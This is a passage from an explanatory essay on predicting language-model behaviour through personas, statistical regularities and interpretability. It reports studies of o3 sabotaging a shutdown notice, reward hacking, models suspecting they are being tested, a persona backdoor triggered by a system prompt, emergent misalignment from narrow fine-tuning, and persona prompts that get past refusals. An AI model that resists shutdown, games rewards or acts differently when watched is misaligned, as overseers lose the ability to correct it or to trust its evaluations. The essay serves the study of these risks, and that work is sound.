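| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | "Bored on a fishing trip" | 8.7% |
| Insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | Preparing materials for a class | 7.1% |

The last row weakens the original control. In GPT-4.1, the innocent purpose confined the change to prompts about teaching rather than preventing it. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the cue, so mentioning a class is not enough by itself to cause misaligned answers.

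Later training can hide a character without removing it. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 35 training steps of four good examples each. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the Python cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

In one experiment, a model did the opposite of what a rational agent would do. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, the model almost never called itself Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original one. It also did so fairly often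 when the prompt told it *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

A forecaster who treated the assistant as wanting to follow instructions would have predicted the opposite. A forecast based on the two prompts sharing most of their words would have been more accurate, but still unreliable, because the results varied widely between training runs. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some trained models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

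### How far a trait spreads

If the character can't supply the rate, perhaps the model's behavior in the area it was trained on can. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers, meaning answers that flatter the user. They varied the training settings and measured how often each trait appeared in the trained subject and in others. The two rates usually followed the rule

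Φ⁻¹(*p*_new) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained),

where *p*_trained is the trait's rate in the trained subject, *p*_new is its rate in a new one, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function used for utilities. Suppose that *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.8 for a model trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs. If half of its medical answers are unsafe, the rule predicts that 31% of its repair answers will be. If 90% are unsafe, it predicts 70%.

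Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median *R*² was 0.94 for sycophancy, which spread almost fully to every new subject, and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medical questions, compared with 0.39–0.66 for the other models.

The slope for unsafe advice also depended on which part of the network was trained. In OLMo-3, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 1.15 after training only the first three layers and 0.69 after training only the last three. Two models trained on the same examples can therefore give equally bad medical advice but differ in how often they give bad advice about sports. A forecaster who asked what sort of character wrote the examples couldn't predict this difference from the examples alone.

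The line is a statistical description, and someone has to train and test several models before using it to predict another. It also covers only subjects that someone has already tested. The idea of a reckless character gives researchers the reason to test medical models on home repairs, and it is the only guide to subjects that have no line.

### Persona vectors

A researcher with access to the network can look for the character before it shows up in the answers. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues represented a trait as a direction in the space of these activations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their method for sycophancy and for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

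One system prompt encourages the trait and another asks for ordinary helpfulness. The researchers collect responses under both, keep those that clearly show or lack the trait, and average the activations over each set. At a given layer, the persona vector is

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector *v* to its activations as it writes. In *PERSONA* (2026), another model rated the responses for inventiveness from 0 to 100. The average was 63.3 without steering, 88.4 after adding the vector once, and 96.1 after adding it twice. Subtracting it once lowered the average to 42.3. Self-interest, which conflicts with safety training, was hard to bring out even with strong steering.

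A high rating for a trait may reflect only how the model talks. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore also records what the model does, such as how much money it shares with another player. These choices matter more to a forecaster than whether the model's explanation sounds generous.

The same vector can also be used to measure how far a response's activations lie in the trait's direction, by projecting them onto *v*. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that shifts in that direction during fine-tuning can predict changes in behavior. Wang and colleagues obtained a similar early warning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic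 persona" feature.

This feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A forecaster who measured the feature would have known that something had changed while the model's answers still fit the old persona.

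Steering also indicates that these directions help produce the behavior. Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Removing them from the model's activations throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a general bad character from the specific bad habit.

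Persona vectors seem to form well before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors extracted early in a base model's training could still steer the finished assistant.

### The assistant axis and persona drift

A model can also shift from the Assistant to another character during an ordinary conversation, without retraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would show this shift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions and kept only the responses in which the model took on the role. They then averaged the activations from those responses to get the role's vector.

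The assistant axis is the model's average activation in its default Assistant persona minus the average of all the role vectors. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. The consultant and reviewer roles are near the Assistant end, and the bard, ghost and hermit roles are near the other.

When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it that it was a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Without steering, it said its name was Qwen. Steering toward the Assistant made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with an assigned persona, such as an eco-extremist. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time.

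Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help. They moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional confessions and demands to describe what being an AI feels like tended to move them away, while requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them in place.

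The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply would move from the previous one. So a forecaster should look at the latest message rather than assume that a model that has drifted will keep drifting. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it influences what the user asks.

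Position on the axis is a weaker predictor of harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The model's position correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39–0.52, which accounts for 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. When a model is far from the Assistant, the Assistant may no longer be the right character to forecast from, but the forecaster still needs to know which character has replaced it.

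Lu and colleagues prevented Qwen's and Llama's activations from falling below the typical Assistant value, to keep the models near the Assistant persona. This cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The result fits the idea that drift away from the Assistant contributes to the harm, but someone who can only read the conversation can't use this method because it requires access to the activations.

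### Assigned personas in new models and prompts

Many researchers assign personas to models to simulate people, for example by asking a model to answer a survey as a retiree. They want to know whether findings about a persona in one model hold in another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), using 57 attributes and seven pairs of small models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version of it with further training.

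Their measure is the change in the log odds of an answer when one attribute changes. Suppose changing a persona's risk tolerance from low to high raises the chance of a bold choice from 50% to 73%, which adds 1 to the log odds. If post-training doubles the effect, the same change should raise the chance to 88%.

A single such multiplier, applied to every attribute, accounted for 64–79% of the size of the trained models' persona effects, compared with a forecast of no effect. Giving each attribute its own multiplier for each type of task improved predictions on new questions by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, with less certain gains elsewhere. In OLMo-3, for example, training strengthened most effects but weakened the effects of gender.

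These finer patterns did not carry over between models. When Zhou and colleagues applied one model's multipliers to another, adjusting only their overall strength, the borrowed multipliers predicted worse than a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. After the prompt was reworded, reusing the old multipliers predicted worse than fitting new ones in all six pairs tested. Changing the prompt's examples or the persona's country often had little effect on the predictions. A forecaster can therefore expect a risk-tolerant persona to keep making bolder choices after a change of model or wording, but should measure again how much bolder they are.

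The underlying model may matter more than the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network whose users were all language models. They took the personas from real accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and gave each model the account's name, biography and up to five of its posts. By rotating the models among the personas, they could separate the influence of the two on how many comments each post received:

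| Different models in the network | Variation explained by the model | Variation explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona got 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b. With four models in the network, knowing the persona did not help predict the comments that Roytburg and Ippolito had left out of the fitting.

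Comments measure how other agents react, though, and a persona may influence what an agent writes without making it more popular. A classifier could identify the model from the wording of the posts 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, which is still 14 times the rate expected from guessing. The underlying model therefore predicts a post's style better than the persona does. The persona might be better at predicting a post's subject or opinions, which this comparison doesn't isolate.

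### Building a persona in from the start

Most assistants acquire their persona after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced one from the start of pretraining. They wrote a constitution of values and used another model to insert short first-person comments, based on those values, into about 10% of the training documents. A document about fraud might contain a comment on honesty. Post-training then taught the model to answer users in the same voice.

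This is a good test of attribution because a forecaster can read the constitution before seeing any of the model's choices. Minder and colleagues tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers false results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model with ordinary pretraining. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the ordinary model ranked learning and creativity highest.

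But a model that received the same comments only near the end of pretraining did not improve on the dilemmas. Someone who knew only the constitution would have made the same forecast for both models. The advantage was also much smaller at 1.7 billion parameters, about 2 points, and it depended on post-training in a matching voice. These are small models, and Minder and colleagues measured which of two options a model assigned a higher probability, not what it would do in a longer task.

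In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with the early comments still cited those articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them. Something learned in pretraining had therefore carried over into the persona's conversations with users.

Further training on chemistry weakened these values, though the models with early comments still scored higher than the others. Resistance to harmful requests declined more. On one set of such requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 5% safety examples brought it back to about 2%. Even a persona present from the start therefore only helps predict a model's choices, and the model still needs testing after each round of training.

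### When to update the persona

A forecaster should keep predicting from the old persona until the model receives training examples or instructions that a different character would be much more likely to produce or follow. Unlike training on secure code, training on a thousand examples of code with hidden security holes is a reason to change the persona, even if the assistant still answers everyday questions normally.

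The forecaster should then apply the new persona first to prompts that share a subject, format or wording with the new material. Before applying it more widely, they should test the model on a few dozen unrelated questions to estimate how often the new persona appears. If 6% of the answers are out of character for the old persona, they should give the new one roughly a 6% chance of appearing on another unrelated question, and still treat the old persona's answer as the most likely.

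If a model's test results are clean after corrective training, the forecaster can return to the old persona to predict responses to ordinary prompts, but not to prompts that resemble the bad examples. During a conversation, the forecaster should reconsider the persona whenever the user's latest message invites another character, and return to the Assistant persona when the user goes back to a routine task. If the developer switches to another model or rewords the persona prompt, the forecaster can keep the general description of the character but should measure its effects again.

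## What statistical and mechanistic descriptions predict that attributions miss

A forecast based on a model's persona, beliefs and desires can be wrong even when those attributions are right. In 2023, GPT-4's success at decoding rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, depended heavily on how likely the decoded sentence was to appear in ordinary text. A user who saw it decode one message correctly might conclude that it knew the rule and wanted to help, and so expect it to decode the next. That forecast could fail if the next message decoded to an unlikely sentence, because neither attribution takes that likelihood into account.

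### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the problem that training had shaped language models to solve, which was predicting the next word of internet text. They therefore expected models to favor likely sequences of words even in tasks with only one correct answer. A biologist might similarly expect birds that bury seeds to have a good memory for places.

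Their argument uses Bayes' theorem. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. For a system that had mastered the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every wrong decoding, so the second would make no difference. For a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly, several candidates remain possible. Suppose the correct decoding fits the coded message ten times as well as a rival does. If both decodings are equally common, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the correct one. If the correct one is a jumble of words a thousand times rarer than its rival, the odds are 100 to 1 against it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it did this calculation,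 not that it does.

To test the idea, they took 100 sentences from a news site, made less likely versions by swapping in unexpected words, and then shuffled those versions to get very unlikely ones. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4's accuracy differed in the expected direction each time:

| Task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|
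| Decoding rot-13, by how likely the answer is | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, by how likely the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding into rot-13, by how likely the input is | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. When the cipher used a shift of 12, which is much rarer online than 13, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

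Attributing uncertainty to the model could explain its errors on rot-13, but a forecaster has to learn about that uncertainty from the model's training or its past errors. A person reading bad handwriting is uncertain too, and is rational to guess the likelier word. But the rule for rot-13 leaves nothing to guess, and a person who had just applied it correctly would have no reason to be unsure about the next message. Forecasters who know about the model's uncertainty can describe it as an agent with a poor view of the letters and strong expectations about sentences, but by then the statistical description has already supplied most of the prediction.

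### Reasoning models and later systems

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason before answering, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the correct output was. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that a preview version did much better than earlier models but decoded 92% of the most likely sentences correctly and only 47% of the least likely.

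For o1, the difference in performance between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was noticeably better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When decoding shift ciphers, it did about as well with a shift of 12 as with the more common shift of 13 on likely sentences, but it did worse with a shift of 12 on less likely ones.

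The length of o1's hidden reasoning also fit the statistical account. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens for the second task. The statistical account could therefore help forecast how long a model will take, or how much its answer will cost, even where accuracy is nearly perfect.

These percentages were measured on systems from 2023 and 2024 and can't be used to estimate how often a 2026 model will decode a cipher. An agent that writes a short program to shift the letters should do no better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones, and McCoy and colleagues suggested running Python code as a possible remedy. They made a comparative claim, that where a model makes mistakes, it should make more of them when the right answer is improbable. To check this on a current model, a researcher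 would turn off its tools, give it the same task with likely and unlikely answers, and compare its accuracy and the length of its reasoning.

Other statistical regularities appear in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to answer "No" to simple questions about sums, and several models from 2026 choose by position when two investments are about equally attractive. In both cases, a model's past answers predict its next one better than its apparent beliefs do, though neither case is a test of output probability.

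### Letters inside tokens

Models also make mistakes because they receive text as tokens, not letters. A word such as "strawberry" may reach the network as two or three tokens, and the input doesn't show the letters inside them. Chat models from 2023 and 2024 often answered that the word contains two *r*'s. Judging by their other answers, these models knew how to spell "strawberry", could count to three and wanted to be correct, so someone using the intentional stance would have wrongly expected them to answer three.

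Someone who knew about tokens would expect the model to have trouble with letters but not with whole words. They would also expect it to do better if it first wrote the word one letter at a time, because each letter would then be a separate token in the context.

However, tokens can't explain every mistake with letters. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and the models got 99.8% and 99.9% right, so they had evidently learned which letters most tokens contain. Tokens don't explain the cipher results either, because each substituted word had as many letters and tokens as the word it replaced. The attribution "it knows how to spell this word" correctly predicts that the model will spell the word when asked, but may not predict its answer to a different question that depends on the spelling.

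### Patience and deadlines

A model can also pass a test of rational choice by following a rule that works only in the range tested. For example, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, of up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts gave a time horizon, the point at which the investment's results would count. With a horizon of one to five years, only the six-month payment arrives in time, so a coherent investor should take it.

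The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 were 95–100% coherent, but the smaller Claude models got their high scores through what Rios-Sialer and colleagues call "a binary heuristic that collapses at longer horizons". The natural attribution from the scores alone, that all of these models understand the deadline and want the money by then, would not predict that collapse.

Suppose the heuristic is to take the early payment whenever the prompt mentions a deadline. With a three-year deadline, a careful, patient investor would make the same choice. With a 20-year deadline, both payments would arrive in time, so the investor would wait for the $500,000, but the rule would still select the $20,000. A score based only on deadlines of one to five years can't distinguish the rule from the investor's reasoning.

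Patience itself was no more stable. One can express impatience as a number *k*, with a reward *r* after *t* days being worth

*V* = *r* / (1 + *kt*)

today. On a standard questionnaire, people have a *k* of about 0.013, which makes $100 in a month worth about $72 now. The models' values were three to eight times lower. At a *k* of 0.003, the same $100 would be worth about $92. But written reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. Someone who had measured patience without reasoning would have needed to measure it again.

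Researchers found the heuristic in the smaller Claude models by studying their choices rather than their internals. Rios-Sialer and colleagues sought a mechanistic description in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the choice changed. This and other methods pointed to the upper half of the network, especially one attention layer. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters in the activations. Attention reduced this graded information to a preference for either sooner or later at the boundary between the user's turn and the assistant's.

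Qwen3-4B represented the deadline but did not act on it sensibly. When the deadline was one to five years, it chose, 47–53% of the time, the payment that would arrive too late. The order of the options, rather than uncertainty, caused this. When no deadline was mentioned, swapping the options did not change its preference. A forecaster who saw that the model had represented the deadline internally, and predicted that it would meet it, would have been right only about half the time. Knowing which option came first would have been much more useful.

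A signal that is easy to read from a model's activations may have little influence on its behavior. A classifier identified a preference for the long term most accurately at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy, but adding that preference to the activations at the same layer had only a weak effect. Adding it worked best a few layers earlier, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

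### What would count as a belief inside a network

If a network can represent a deadline and then ignore it, finding a representation isn't enough to establish a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 for deciding when an internal representation qualifies. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarize them. Applied to the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they look like this:

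| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation should usually be right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | "Canberra is the capital" registers as true |
| Coherence | It should fit with related representations | "Canberra is not the capital" registers as false |
| Uniformity | It should work across subjects | The same signal separates true from false statements about medicine |
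| Use | It should help produce the model's output | Changing the signal changes what the model tells the quiz writer |

A representation that met all four standards would be valuable for forecasting. A researcher could read the model's belief about Canberra from one sentence and predict its answers to many questions, including ones nobody had asked it yet. Use is the most important standard for forecasting, and the representation of the deadline in Qwen3-4B failed it.

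Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small classifier that receives only the network's activations. To train one, they give the network sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", labeled true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labeled false. They record the activations *h* at one layer for each sentence. A simple probe then calculates a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

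and calls a sentence true if *s* is above zero. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe's verdicts match the labels as well as possible. Finally, the researchers test it on sentences that it has not received before. If it does well, the activations contain information that separates the true sentences from the false ones.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a truth probe on affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed to generalize to sentences containing "not". Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two directions in the activations that carry information about truth, one that stays the same for affirmative and negated sentences and one that reverses when the sentence is negated.

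Suppose a probe picks up a signal of strength 2 from the general direction and 3 from the reversing one. A true affirmative sentence scores 2 + 3 = 5 and a false one scores −5, so the probe looks excellent. But a true negated sentence scores 2 − 3 = −1 and a false one scores +1, so the probe gets both wrong. The two directions can't be distinguished using a training set of only affirmative sentences. A researcher using this probe would expect the model to agree with "Canberra is not the capital of Australia."

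Later probes largely overcame this problem. According to Friedman and Duede, the general truth direction found by Bürger and colleagues carries over to new statements and unfamiliar topics. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had already argued that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth that holds across datasets. They also argued that intervening on this structure can make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. Friedman and Duede accept that these results suggest a representation that meets the standards of accuracy and uniformity. It is less certain that models use this representation, since Goldstein and Levinstein consider the recent evidence unclear.

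### Why a successful probe may not settle the attribution

A probe may also track a property that merely coincides with truth in its training data. Most true sentences in such a dataset are also widely believed, so the labels don't determine which of the two properties the probe finds. Common misconceptions, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, are widely believed but false. If the probe tracks popularity, a forecaster who relies on it will overestimate how often the model endorses them. Researchers found a related problem in a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, where probes gave very different results depending on whether the pieces were labeled "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

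Friedman and Duede are more concerned about the distinction philosophers draw between believing something and accepting it, which a better set of true and false sentences wouldn't capture. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptances can guide behavior, fit together and occur in many subjects, so a representation of one could pass the same tests as a representation of a belief. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief should change only with the evidence.

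The difference between believing something and merely accepting it matters when an agent fixing a program skips a failing test because it assumes the test is faulty. If the agent believes this, it should still skip the test when the code controls a medical device, but if it has only accepted it to get the job done, the higher stakes should make it check the test first. A researcher could find out which is true by varying the stakes and the evidence separately, holding the other fixed each time. Reading the activations once, while the agent is skipping the test, wouldn't be enough.

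Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behavior in many settings. They suggest varying the model's training and system prompt, the type of request, the tools available, and the amount of earlier text in the context. They also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The investment test with short deadlines was not severe, because the smaller Claude models could pass it with a crude rule.

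An example from neuroscience shows how observing behavior can guide the search for mechanisms. Researchers studying electric fish had mapped the animals' responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. Observations of the fish catching prey showed that prey produce much narrower signals. When the researchers applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

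Behavior alone can also yield useful predictions. Geng and colleagues asked models about topics such as banning single-use plastics, then gave them a choice between single-use and reusable utensils. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after they debated the topic or read about it. Another study found that hallucinated answers read more like stories than accurate ones do, so a reader can be suspicious of an unusually story-like answer. This requires only a statistical description of the text, without a truth probe or any claim about what the model believes.

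But behavioral tests have the same weakness that Friedman and Duede find in probes. They acknowledge that behavior in one setting may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. Internal evidence could still be the best available for forecasting a model's behavior in an untested setting.

### Forecasts from inside the network

Internal evidence is most useful when a model's outputs give a false impression of what it will do later. Researchers sometimes train models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks. A forecaster who saw only such a model's answers would attribute ignorance to it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to study these models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing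 it. A forecaster who knew this would expect the knowledge to come back under the right conditions. Similarly, the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o became more active while the model's answers still passed every misalignment test.

More behavioral tests may not help if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. To detect such suspicions, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built tools that each use two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a short description of an activation in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, and the finished tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

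The tool found signs that Claude suspected a test more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports figures of 26% for a set of coding tests and under 1% for ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the model's underlying beliefs as unobservable, so they validated the readings by changing the situation and checking that the readings changed as expected, which is close to what Friedman and Duede ask for. The check shows that the readings respond to the right kind of difference, but a forecaster also needs to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does.

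In another case, the descriptions predicted a switch of language. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In five of these conversations, each involving a different language, the model's activations represented that language well before the model began writing in it. Someone reading only the English text up to that point would have had little reason to expect the switch.

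Detecting one behavior is easier than describing a model's whole state. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Probes for the signal can flag cheating as it happens. The title attributes knowledge to the models, but monitoring requires only that the signal reliably accompany cheating. Single neurons can also serve as detectors. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually recognize harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

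### From full mechanisms to translations

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain a network by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from this goal and toward safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain. Tools that describe internal activity in words have progressed faster, and Anthropic now uses them for some of its monitoring, though not yet as its main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

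The change is partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative to forecasters. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons in very large models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and have concise descriptions. If they are right, mechanistic descriptions may become much easier to produce. But predicting when a neuron will fire is different from predicting a reply, which depends on many neurons across many tokens.

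### Why the translations sound like thoughts

Descriptions of activations often mention what a model suspects, plans or wants. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) encourages this vocabulary by introducing activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts". Another reason for the vocabulary is that the component that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, trained on human text, where people normally explain behavior in terms of beliefs and desires.

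Before training the two copies to reconstruct activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the style of those summaries survived the later training. According to Dubach, Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries under instructions to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. A description that reads like an inner monologue is therefore weak evidence that the network has one.

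Still, the vocabulary may be partly justified. The descriptions have to be short, and training rewards them for containing enough information to rebuild the activation. A sentence such as "the user is really a Russian speaker" could summarize many activations efficiently, which is Dennett's test for a real pattern. But the two copies could in principle use "Russian speaker" as a code for something else and still rebuild the activation. The descriptions also contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually more reliable than the details, as are claims that recur over several neighboring tokens.

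Editing a description of a model's activations and observing the effect on the model tests the description better than judging how plausible it sounds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet in which Claude planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the network. The model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only at a sufficient strength, and the intervention worked only about half the time. One edited line was about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Attributing a plan to the model predicted the direction of the change, but would have led a forecaster to expect a cleaner result.

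Claude's unexpected replies in Russian show how attributions and other descriptions can complement each other. The translated activations suggested that Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. A simpler explanation was that the word "vodka" in the user's message had triggered the switch. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. Attributing to Claude a mistaken belief about the user predicts this result, and also predicts that clearly stating that the user speaks only English should reduce the problem.

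The attribution then led the researchers to a cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Unlike the attribution, this explanation suggests that the problem should affect the languages in the faulty data and disappear in a model trained on a corrected version. Attributing a mistaken belief to the model is enough to guide edits to a prompt, but predicting whether the next model will have the same problem requires knowing about the data.

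## Case investigations of apparent motives in observed behavior

To test whether the word "vodka" in a prompt had caused Claude to answer in Russian, researchers replaced it with "champagne." Claude still answered in Russian. This method, called counterfactual prompting, tests an explanation by changing the part of the prompt that the explanation relies on. It can also test claims about motives. Anyone who can send a model messages can use it, because it requires no access to the network's internals.

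An investigation usually starts with one striking transcript. Suppose an agent repairing a program deletes a log of its own errors. It may want to hide its mistakes, or it may be following an instruction to leave the folder tidy. Both explanations fit the transcript, so the investigator looks for cases where they predict different behavior. An agent that wants to hide its mistakes should keep a log that records no errors, and should delete a log of its errors even without the tidiness instruction. An agent that is tidying up should delete either log when given the instruction and keep both without it. Because replies vary from run to run, the investigator tries each version many times and compares how often the agent deletes the log.

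### The shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, had models solve a series of math problems. Partway through, the models were notified that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* (2025) presented this as a possible "survival drive".

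The sabotage could have come from a desire to survive, a desire to finish the problems, or uncertainty about which of two instructions took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried versions of the prompt for which these explanations predict different behavior. The table compares the predictions with the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming that either desire, if present, is stronger than the model's tendency to follow instructions.

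| Prompt | Wants to survive | Wants to finish | Unsure of priorities | Runs that complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Resists | Resists | Often resists | 7% |
| Warns of a shutdown and asks the model to allow it | Resists | Resists | Resists less | 84% |
| Puts shutdown above all other instructions | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Adds that a newer model will replace this one | Resists more | Resists | Complies | 100% |
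| Original, but shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

Only uncertainty about priorities predicts all five results. The same clarified prompts also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini.

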